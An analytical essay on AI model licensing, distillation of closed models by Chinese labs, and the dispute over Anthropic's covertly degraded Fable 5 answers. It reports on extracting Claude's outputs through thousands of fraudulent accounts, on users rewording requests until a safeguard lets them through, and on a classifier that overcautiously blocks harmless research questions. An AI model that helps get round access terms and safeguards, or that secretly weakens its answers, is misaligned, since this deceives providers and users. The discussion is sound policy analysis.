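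K3's licence also has two broad exemptions. A company of any size can use the model internally without an agreement or a label, as long as it doesn't make the model or its output available to anyone else. A company that reaches K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified hosting partners also needs neither. If K2.5 had come with the second exemption and Fireworks had been a certified partner, Cursor would not have had to display anything. The label therefore matters less to Moonshot than it first appears, since companies can avoid it by using a certified host.

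Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low", because almost every cloud company that sells access to models exceeds it. It expects Moonshot to take a share of the hosts' revenue. Revenue sharing would give the developer a direct return, which permissive licences never secured, but it creates a legal problem. The American government may have little power to stop companies from downloading a public file, because the law could treat the file as information. It has clearer powers over contracts with foreign companies. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts could no longer lawfully pay the developer or do other business with it.

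Some programmers object that licences with these clauses are not open source in the usual sense. A few days after K2's release, Maffulli (2025) asked other licensing specialists about its display rule in *A new kind of badgeware license?* "Badgeware" is software that must display its author's name or logo. The Open Source Initiative has approved at least one licence with such a requirement, so a badge alone does not necessarily disqualify a licence. A rule that applies only to large companies is harder to reconcile with the Initiative's definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against particular groups. Moonshot avoids the argument by calling K3 "open weight".

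### Could copyleft work for models?

Developers could instead use a copyleft licence to make companies share what they build, but what a company would have to share is less clear for models than for ordinary software. The GPL, a copyleft licence for programs, requires source code, which it defines as the preferred form for making changes. The weights might be enough for fine-tuning, which changes them directly, but changing what the model originally learned requires the training data and code. A copyleft licence for models would have to specify which of these it covers, and a developer that withholds its own data could hardly demand that others publish theirs.

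The licence would also have to define a derived model. A fine-tuned or compressed copy clearly counts. A model trained only on another model's answers contains none of the other model's weights, and developers usually try to control this kind of training through separate terms of service.

Ordinary copyleft would not have affected Cursor, which never distributed Composer 2's weights, but the AGPL's rule for online services would have. If Moonshot had adapted that rule to K2.5, Cursor would have had to offer Composer 2's weights to all its users, including any who worked for rivals. Cursor would have saved a quarter of the computing power by building on K2.5, but given away the model it used the rest to train. It would probably have chosen a base model with a less restrictive licence, even if that model was slightly weaker, and Moonshot would have received neither an improved model nor any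 credit.

Copyleft is therefore most useful to a developer whose model is much better than the permissive alternatives. Selling exceptions can also help the developer. Ultralytics, for example, releases its YOLO image-recognition models under the AGPL and sells a different licence to companies that want to keep their products private. A company can then contribute its work or pay, whichever costs less.

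Even a strict copyleft licence would do little about hosts that undercut a developer's prices, because a host that runs K3 unchanged has no improved weights to publish. Copyleft would most burden companies like Cursor, which add a lot of their own work, and would not burden the companies that compete most directly with the developer.

Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025) propose a further extension in *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*. Their licence for open-source code would require a company that trained a generative model on the code to release the model on open terms. A programmer who shared code under this licence could stop a company from turning it into a closed product.

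This proposal applies to training data, so it would not directly govern a company that fine-tunes released weights. If copyright law already allows companies to train on public code without permission, they don't need the licence and can ignore its conditions, and courts in different countries may disagree about whether the law allows this. Shanklin and colleagues also acknowledge that an open model is easier to misuse than ordinary open-source code, and argue that their licence would need regulation alongside it. A licence that forced the release of every model trained on a popular piece of code could force the release of dangerous ones too.

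### Can developers enforce their terms?

In the United States, a developer may struggle to show that it owns a copyright in its weights. The Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that copyright requires some original expression and that hard work alone is not enough. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that the author must also be human. An automatic process sets the billions of numbers in a model, so the millions of dollars Moonshot spent on training may not help it claim copyright. Moonshot could reply that its engineers made creative choices about the data and design, but a judge might decide that these choices shaped how the model works without making the numbers human expression.

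Whether model weights have copyright affects how a developer can enforce an open licence. In 2008, an American appeals court held, in a case about free software for controlling model trains, that breaking the conditions of the software's licence could infringe copyright. That gave developers a much stronger remedy than a claim for breach of contract, because someone who gives a product away finds it hard to prove a financial loss. If weights have no copyright, users do not need permission to copy them, and the developer loses this remedy.

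The developer could still argue that the company accepted a contract, which is a fairly strong argument if the company clicked a button to agree to terms, and a weaker one if it downloaded a file with a short permission notice inside. A contract does not normally bind someone who gets a copy from a third party and never agreed to the terms. Copyright clearly covers the code and documentation Moonshot releases with K3, which gives Moonshot some protection, but a rich company can write its own versions of both.

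Many developers also handle licences carelessly. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues (2026) examined thousands of models and datasets with permissive labels such as MIT. They call it "permissive washing" when work carries such a label without the legal text needed to make it effective. About 96% of the models lacked the full text of the licence, and only about 3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications built on models with the right documents, only about 6% passed those documents on.

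Many of these failures begin with the developer, because a user cannot preserve a notice that was never supplied. They usually hurt no one, since most developers who choose the MIT label want people to use their work, and few would sue over missing paperwork. The problem is more serious when an unusual condition gets lost. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue that companies use to check licences automatically, categorises Kimi K2's licence as "Permissive". A company that checked only the category would not learn that a successful product has to display Kimi's name.

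A developer must also notice that someone has used its model. Fynn identified Composer 2's base model because Cursor had left Kimi's name where a user could read it. The matching tokenizer, the part of a model that cuts text into tokens, was good supporting evidence but not proof, because a company can copy a tokenizer and train new weights for it.

If both sets of weights are public, researchers can check for reuse by comparing them directly, since fine-tuning tends to leave many of the original patterns in place, but the findings can be disputed. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of a Qwen model, and concluded that Huawei had reused Alibaba's weights. Huawei denied it. If a model is available only as a service, outsiders can examine only its answers. A developer can train its model to give a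 secret, unusual reply to a particular phrase and then try the phrase on suspected copies, but extensive further training may remove this response.

Display rules are especially hard to enforce because the companies most likely to break them conceal the base model, which also keeps the developer from finding out. Hosting rules are easier to check because a host has to tell customers which model it is selling.

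Developers still have some power over companies that use their weights, even without going to court. Cursor disclosed which model Composer 2.5 was built on after a few days of embarrassment, without a lawsuit. A developer can also offer early access, technical help or a discount to companies that cooperate. These methods work best on well-known companies that expect to need the developer again. A small company that wants one model and cares little about its reputation has much less to lose.

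### Has a developer who chose a permissive licence given up any complaint?

Some people think the licence settles disputes like this. A developer that releases a model under the MIT licence has given everyone permission to sell it, so the developer cannot complain when someone does. It could have chosen stricter terms, as Mistral did for Devstral 2. Companies also rely on these permissions when they plan, and nobody could safely build on a free model if its developer could demand a share once a product succeeded.

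This argument is convincing about payment, and even more so for K2.5 than for a model under the plain MIT licence, because Moonshot had thought about large commercial users and decided what to ask of them. A company that read the licence could reasonably conclude that Moonshot only wanted its name displayed.

One reply is that developers do not choose freely. Moonshot was an unknown company whose closed model had failed, and it might have attracted few users if it had charged them. But ordinary competition doesn't void an agreement. A new restaurant that gives away meals to attract customers cannot bill them for those meals once it is famous. The reply would be stronger if the largest cloud companies had agreed to boycott every model with a payment clause, since they would then be partly responsible for the developer's weak position.

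The MIT licence allows a company to sell a model without showing the developer's name in the interface, so the developer cannot fairly object to that omission. It can still object if the company claims to have trained the model from scratch. Individual researchers also have an interest in honest credit, because their careers depend on people knowing what they built, and they may have had no say in the licence.

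Customers were not party to the licence and gave up nothing under it, so a company that deceives them about a product's origin wrongs them even if the developer does not mind. A company that built on an MIT-licensed model could therefore owe its customers an answer about which model it used, while owing the developer no announcement.

A developer that regrets its generosity can change the terms of its next model, as Moonshot did with K3. Changing the terms of a model that others have already built on would be much harder to justify. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on the same K2.5 weights it had used in March. Under the public licence, its success gave Moonshot a claim to a more prominent label, but not to a share of the revenue.

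## Is training on a closed model's answers the same kind of free riding?

Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K3. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and sells access to its answers. Its terms forbid customers to train competing models on those answers without permission, but a competitor can collect them and do so anyway, which is a form of distillation. An April 2026 editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard noted that leading American AI companies regard this as free riding, because it lets rivals build similar products without paying for the research. In July, the US government accused Moonshot of using distillation to build K3.

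### How distillation works

To train a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", a developer collects prompts for tasks the student should do well, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. The developer then throws out the bad answers and trains the student to predict the remaining text one token at a time. A student trained on a million good solutions to programming problems becomes more likely to write similar ones.

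In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a small example of training on a closed model's answers, which Reuters describes in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, carried by The Straits Times. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

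The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published in 2015, uses the teacher's probability for every possible next token as well as its text. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 60%, "so" 30% and "hence" 10%. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a word and *q* is the student's, training reduces −Σ *p* log *q*, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A customer who buys answers sees only the word the teacher produced, say "therefore", and can only reduce −log *q* for that word. The student would need many more examples to learn how often the teacher produces "so".

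Nathan Lambert, who helped build Ai2's Olmo models, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that closed services don't provide enough information for the original method of distillation. People who accuse a company of distilling Claude mean that it trained a model on Claude's text or used Claude for related jobs, such as grading that model's attempts.

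Much distillation is uncontroversial. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore distinguishes authorised distillation from the "adversarial" kind, which companies carry out without permission from the original model's developer.

### Buying answers on terms

A company that trains on a closed model's answers gets none of that model's weights and needs its own base model, so in that sense it takes less than Cursor took from Moonshot. But Moonshot offered its weights to everybody, whereas Anthropic offers answers only to customers who accept its terms.

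A distiller may also have paid for every answer, like someone who buys a theatre ticket, films the play and uses the film to stage a rival production. The ticket price covered watching the play, and the theatre might have refused to sell the ticket if it had known the buyer planned to film.

Cullity's time-share example fits this case better than it fits most uses of open weights, because the distiller has accepted terms and then broken them, while relying on its own customers to follow its terms of sale. The complaint therefore doesn't depend on AI labs having a cooperative scheme among themselves. A company that distils Claude against Anthropic's terms has refused to do what the developer asked, unlike one that keeps to an Apache licence.

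The distiller could still object that the terms are unreasonable. If every publisher could forbid readers from writing competing textbooks, almost everyone would be worse off, and Cullity's second condition would excuse people who ignored the ban. This objection is strongest against a term that stops a university from using a few thousand answers in an experiment. It is weaker against a term that stops a competitor from copying a product's most valuable skills, especially if the competitor could have bought answers from a company that allows such use.

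Weak enforcement also makes the terms less clear as a rule of fair play. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, academics and open developers used to worry about losing access to closed models, but until the recent Chinese cases there was only one prominent example of a provider restricting a company's accounts. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk testified that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and he answered "Partly" when asked whether his own company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's technology.

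If few people criticised companies for distilling, the industry had at most a weak rule against it in Tosi's sense, even though the contracts forbade it. But a customer that accepted a contract had made a promise, and lying about its identity to get an account would be wrong whatever the industry's habits were.

### What the accusers allege and what they have shown

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models. Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries,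 so the alleged use also broke its regional restrictions.

Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible. It cited, among other evidence, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and said the timing of MiniMax's activity matched that company's public product plans. These claims are specific and would be embarrassing to get wrong, but Anthropic only described the records in its post and did not publish them.

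Others found the general accusation credible. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies Chinese AI, told the Senate in written testimony in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models (Toner, 2026). The White House issued a memo on the subject the next day. A Chinese spokesman quoted in PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* urged the United States to "respect facts" and stop suppressing China's technological development.

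In June, Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba's Qwen lab had carried out the largest distillation campaign against it so far. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" in developing K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Nusca's *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI's growing industrial distillation problem* (2026) reported the same accusation in *Fortune*.

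If a Chinese model calls itself Claude, that suggests it was trained on Claude's text. It doesn't show how the developer got the text, because people post Claude's answers all over the internet and some publish whole collections of them for training.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of these campaigns, and claims that the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory says Moonshot trained K3 on "significant" data from Fable 5. The agencies may have secret evidence, but the part of the advisory that names the companies doesn't include the records behind its conclusions.

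Some details are also puzzling. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gave away under the Apache licence, so training on that model's answers would not extract anything restricted. These oddities are a reason to want an independent check, though they don't refute the main accusation.

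The best public evidence that Chinese developers have trained on American models' answers comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. Such papers do not show that developers used false accounts or that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable.

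American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their own government where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

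### How much does distillation help?

Lambert estimates in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Ai2 used 20 billion tokens of example answers to fine-tune Olmo 3, and he thinks ten times that amount would have been reasonable. The two labs may therefore have gathered enough to improve their models noticeably. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect.

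Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens for K3's output. At that price, 150 billion to 400 billion tokens would cost $2.25 million to $6 million. That is tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, so Anthropic might feel cheated even by a distiller that paid for every answer.

The number of tokens is a poor guide to their value, though. Lambert notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student worse, so a lab has to do its own research to find out what helps. He adds in *How distillation is used today* that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the most capable one.

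He also thinks distillation matters less than it used to. It mainly helps early in fine-tuning, when the student model imitates good answers, and is most useful when a lab has little experience in a subject it is entering. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the student learns from its own attempts at tasks, and answers bought from another model cannot replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power at that stage. As labs put more effort into reinforcement learning, a smaller share of a model's ability comes from imitation.

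The timing of K3's release makes a large contribution from Fable 5 less likely. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 puts Fable's launch only 37 days before K3's. Fable's suspension soon after launch probably left even less time to collect answers. Lambert concludes that Fable likely had no effect on K3. Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers in a late round of fine-tuning, so Kratsios may be right that Moonshot used Fable even if Lambert is right that it made little difference. Earlier Claude models had been available for much longer.

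American officials believe the overall effect is large. The September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development, and an American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that people have oversold the effect and that Chinese labs would keep progressing without access to American models.

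Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, reached a similar conclusion after visiting Chinese labs. In *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, he predicts that losing access would temporarily set some of them back, and would hurt independent start-ups more than large technology companies, which have plenty of data from their own products. He has also suggested that labs used to copying may never learn what they need to take the lead. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

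According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* mentions a joint American and British assessment that puts K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. A gap of six months could mean that Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation, or that they are good at research but have fewer chips.

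Amodei believes distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert gives an example of a student model overtaking its teacher. For a time, Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic distilling Opus well.

Anthropic claims that acting against both distillation and chip smuggling might give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That would be roughly two to four times the present gap, but the estimate combines the two policies, so it can't show how much distillation alone has narrowed the lead. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without a closed model's answers and compare the results. Chinese labs could do this privately, but they have little reason to publish what they find while American officials are threatening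 sanctions.

Distillation may already have made closed labs less open. Google used to show users the reasoning behind Gemini's answers, and outside researchers based early studies of reasoning models on it. Google then hid the reasoning, and Lambert thinks it probably did so because it feared distillation. If he is right, honest researchers lost something useful because competitors might have trained on it. The American agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

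### Punishing fraud, scale or the technique

Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that governments should punish fraud and leave distillation itself alone. He would sanction labs that use networks of fake accounts to copy a competitor's model on an industrial scale, but would treat distilling a deliberately open model as fair competition. He thinks a ban on distillation would be impossible to enforce because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also thinks it would protect two or three frontier labs and harm everyone else.

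Fedasiuk wants an independent body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to verify accusations before the government acts on them. When he wrote in August, the evidence about who was responsible had come from the labs that claimed to be victims. Those labs compete with the accused companies and gain commercially if customers become afraid to use Chinese models. He adds that a company that wants the government to treat its model's answers as strategic assets should do more to protect them.

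Fedasiuk admits that "intellectual property theft" is a doubtful description, because a model's answers have no human author and so no copyright. He prefers trade-secret law, arguing that the secret is the behaviour a competitor can reconstruct from millions of conversations. A commentary published by LawAI, a research institute, calls such a claim very unlikely to succeed on the facts the labs have described. American law generally lets people study a product they obtained honestly, and a company that sells answers to the public has trouble calling them secret. The commentary agrees with Fedasiuk that false identities are the more serious legal problem. Breaking a website's terms alone does not usually violate the American law against computer fraud.

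Much of the industry takes a similar position. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, describes distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. It accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern that targeted rules should address. By August, the letter had about 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI), but not Anthropic. Lambert's newsletter business also signed.

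OpenAI's signature is consistent with its stated view of openness. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the company has warned against distillation, but that a spokesperson said advances in Chinese open-weight models were no argument against openness.

Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever wanted to ban open-weight models and agreed with the letter that governments should use targeted measures. He wants them to stop "industrial-scale distillation" because it saves computing power, which lets China partly make up for the chips it can't get because of American export controls. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will gain military superiority or use AI to repress its own people, and says that whether the resulting models have open weights matters much less.

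Fedasiuk and Amodei would both act against a Chinese lab that used thousands of false accounts. They might disagree about a lab that bought ten million answers in its own name from an American company willing to serve it. Nobody would have deceived the seller, so on Fedasiuk's argument any breach of the terms would be a matter for the civil courts. Amodei's argument would still apply, because the lab would save just as much computing power. His argument is about national security, and it would justify restricting distillation even if every distiller were honest and paid a fair price.

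*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), written for a group allied with President Trump, treats distillation as part of a coordinated Chinese campaign of theft and sabotage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries that the stakes will rise as AI systems begin to help build their successors.

In April, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess attacks on closed models, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

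Lambert fears that such measures will discourage lawful work. In Interconnects, he objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it makes an ordinary method sound criminal, and would rather call the misconduct "jailbreaking or abuse". He accepts that developers should be able to stop people from extracting information the developers did not mean to reveal. But he thinks a vague law could make small companies and universities afraid to use Chinese open-weight models, which he thinks would take at least six months to replace.

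He also says it can be hard to tell which models a rule would cover. A developer might use GPT to make a small set of examples, then use them to train a specialised model to turn PDF files into clean text. The developer could then use the specialised model to prepare a huge collection of documents for training a new language model. GPT contributed to the new model, but hardly anyone would call it a copy of GPT.

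One could go further and allow American open-weight labs to distil closed models, so that they could compete with Qwen and Kimi. This would give the public better free models, at least for a while. It would also make Anthropic and OpenAI supply their competitors for the price of the answers, even if that was small compared with the cost of their research. The two companies could respond by hiding more information, raising prices or offering their best models only inside their own products. Requiring them to allow distillation for an agreed fee would be fairer to them, though somebody would have to set the fee.

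### Can labs that trained on other people's writing complain?

Many people have little sympathy for the closed labs, which trained their own models on books, articles and software without asking the authors. Westenberg argues in *The Great AI Double Standard* that training Claude on other people's work and distillation, which trains another model on Claude's answers, are either both fair use or both theft.

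Fedasiuk replies that Anthropic was at least answerable for what it did. Authors sued it in an American court over pirated books, and it paid $1.5 billion to settle, whereas Anthropic has no court where it could make Moonshot pay. This shows that the two companies face different consequences, but not that their conduct differed. The settlement also did nothing for the many people whose websites ended up in training data.

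A comparison of the ways in which companies obtain training material is more useful.

| | Public web pages | Pirated books | Claude's answers, bought under a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Usually nobody asked | None | Anthropic had expressly refused |
| Deception | Usually none | Not necessarily | The buyer lied about who it was |
| Contract | Often none | None with the author | The buyer accepted terms that forbid the use |
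| Substitution | The model sometimes replaces a visit to the page | The model may compete with some books | The new model competes directly with Claude |
| Payment to the source | Usually none | None before the settlement | The price of the answers |

Anthropic has a stronger complaint about deception and breach of contract than someone who puts an essay on a public website, where strangers can read it without giving their names or agreeing to anything. Anthropic required customers to accept its terms and refused to sell to Chinese companies, so customers who gave a false name kept it from turning them away. The difference largely disappears if a website forbids AI training and a lab collects its pages anyway.

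Writers have a stronger complaint about payment than the closed model's developer, since the distiller paid for the model's answers while most writers got nothing. It is harder to judge who has the stronger complaint about substitution. A distilled coding model can take customers from Claude immediately, whereas no single essay makes much difference to a chatbot. But a chatbot trained on millions of essays may reduce the demand for essayists in general, and no essayist was in a position to bargain over that.

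In 2025, before Anthropic settled the lawsuit over its use of books, the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Both kinds of training could be treated consistently by applying the same distinction, between what a company learns and how it gets the material, to distillation. Training on a model's answers would then be acceptable, but getting them by fraud would not, which is close to Fedasiuk's position. Anthropic can therefore object to false accounts without condemning its own use of public text, but it would be inconsistent to claim that nobody may learn from another's work without permission.

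Anthropic can have a valid complaint about distillation even if it is being hypocritical. If Anthropic wronged thousands of writers, they have a claim against Anthropic, and Moonshot's distilling Claude does nothing to satisfy it. The writers may benefit from downloading K3 for free, but so can everyone else, including people who wrote nothing.

The objection also applies to companies that sell Chinese models. Databricks, an American data company, offers Moonshot's Kimi models on terms that forbid customers from using their output to "build, train, distill, develop, or improve" anything that competes with them. Databricks signed the July letter defending distillation, although the letter did not say that companies should ignore such terms. It isn't clear from the terms whether Moonshot asked for the ban. If it did, it can hardly argue that Anthropic's similar terms can be ignored.

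The ban does not apply to a company that downloads Kimi's weights and runs them itself. That company has to follow only Moonshot's licence. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model and had a legal way to do so. If it had bought the same answers under Databricks' terms to build a competitor to Kimi, it would have broken its contract.

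## Do closed labs return as much as they take from open research?

Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. In June 2026 it also limited how far its newest model, Claude Fable 5, would help people build their own frontier models, and at first it planned to hide this limit from them. Some critics objected mainly to the deception. Others objected to the limit itself, because Anthropic had built Claude on ideas that other people published freely. Anthropic apologised for the secrecy but kept the limit.

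### The Fable 5 dispute

Fable 5, released on 9 June, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to Fable 5. If a classifier detects a risky request about biology or cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic chose a different method for requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a large language model across many chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from the 319-page system card, Anthropic's account of the new model's abilities and risks. Fable would still answer, but without the user knowing, Anthropic would make the answers less useful by rewriting the prompt, altering the model's internal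 calculations or adding a small set of retrained weights.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Claude about as much as the average customer, Anthropic would have weakened roughly 30% of the answers they received. They were probably heavier users than average, which would make the figure lower.

Anthropic's main stated reason was safety. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the company does not want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards, though it is unsure how serious this risk is. Anthropic's terms already ban using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit also stops people who would ignore the terms.

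*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a later statement in which Anthropic explained the secrecy. Users who can see when a safeguard triggers can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought a hidden one could be narrower, ready sooner and less likely to catch harmless requests.

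Criticism began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it came from both open-model researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly.

On 10 June, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said it would send these requests to Opus 4.8 too, and tell the user each time. Customers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal that gave the reason, unless they had set up an automatic switch to another model.

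### What was wrong with hiding the limit

A programmer who got a poor answer from the original Fable could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. Academics who test models had a similar problem. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* mentions critics' fear that the policy would prevent them from benchmarking Fable. An academic who measured how well Fable could help train other models might have unknowingly published a score that was too low.

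Hidden limits could also worry far more people than they affected. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that a visible switch in 0.3% of cases would do less damage than a hidden limit in 0.03%, if the hidden limit made customers suspicious of 3% of their requests. He also points out that elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic lists the danger that its models might undermine research at other AI companies. Anthropic meant models acting on their own initiative, but its hidden safeguard would have had a similar effect on purpose.

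A company that had invented every part of its model would still have wronged its customers by secretly selling them worse answers, so this complaint doesn't depend on what Anthropic owes to open research. Telling users about the limit largely resolves the complaint.

Making the safeguard visible also made it broader. Anthropic warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests while the company improved its classifiers. One reader of Nathan Lambert's newsletter complained that a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning had triggered the safeguards. Researchers could now see when the safeguard applied, but some probably lost help that the hidden version would have given them.

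### What was wrong with the limit itself

Lambert, who builds open models, objected to both the secrecy and the limit. He wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best model in the world to help with his own profession. He called the policy a mix of reasonable safety measures and "market entrenchment tactics". After the reversal, he wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, and that the secrecy had damaged his trust in the company more than a restriction would have.

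His remaining objection is that science needs many independent people to check and develop each other's ideas, which they cannot do if only a few companies have the best tools. He thinks Anthropic should have set up a programme to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the limit.

Anthropic has since done something like this for other fields. According to its September system card for Fable 5.1, verified life scientists can use a version with fewer biology safeguards, and a similar programme for cybersecurity was due soon. The card's introduction mentions neither an equivalent for AI researchers nor the limit on AI development, so Anthropic may have changed or dropped the limit.

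Andrew Ng, who used to lead the Google Brain research team, made the most direct complaint about reciprocity. He argued that the whole field, including Anthropic, had gained enormously from open research, and that his former team had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, for anyone to use. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to use its tools to write competing software, or Google forbidding them to use its search engine to research rival ones.

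Ng is right about the debt, if "debt" means only that Anthropic benefited. But Google published the transformer without asking readers to share their own work, and on the accounts of fair play discussed earlier, such a gift creates no duty to help others in turn. Anthropic also leaves others free to use the transformer and declines to sell only one kind of help from its own product. OpenAI's and Google's terms include similar bans on building competing models. The better argument against such restrictions is that if every lab adopted them, each would learn from the others' publications while denying outsiders its best research tool, and university researchers would fall further behind the labs whose claims they are supposed to check.

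Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic had exempted itself. In a thread that Willison quotes, he argued that a leading lab that wants to slow AI down should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, which is not quite right because a rival could use the model to build a better one. Howard himself wants faster and more widely shared progress, so his proposal is mainly a test of whether Anthropic's behaviour fits its stated reason.

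Anthropic could reply that holding back alone achieves little. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while competitors continued. Anthropic could also reply that it matters who develops AI. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If so, a careful lab may reasonably use a tool that it withholds from careless ones.

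Any lab could give the first reply, including the ones Anthropic worries about. The second works better against a reckless competitor than against a university group that could not afford to train a frontier model anyway. According to thezvi, Anthropic said its main targets were foreign adversaries, which strengthens the case for exempting known academics. Thezvi thinks it is fair for a company to keep its product from helping competitors, even if its motive is partly commercial. That defence is reasonable, but a company that relies on it can't also present the limit as purely a safety measure.

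In November, Anthropic took a small step towards what Howard asked for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes its promise to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models' capabilities. Häggström thinks the wait is far too short. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that safety and security work are exempt, and that Anthropic decides which work counts.

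The wait also does little to give outsiders equal access. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Under the new rule, Anthropic's researchers could still have used such a model for more than three months before the public could.

### What closed labs take

Closed labs have taken many methods from published research, most famously the transformer. They also use the Adam algorithm, which adjusts a model's weights during training, and many methods for making large models cheaper to run. Anthropic trained Fable partly on public web pages and datasets. It also used text generated by other models, which may have been Anthropic's own.

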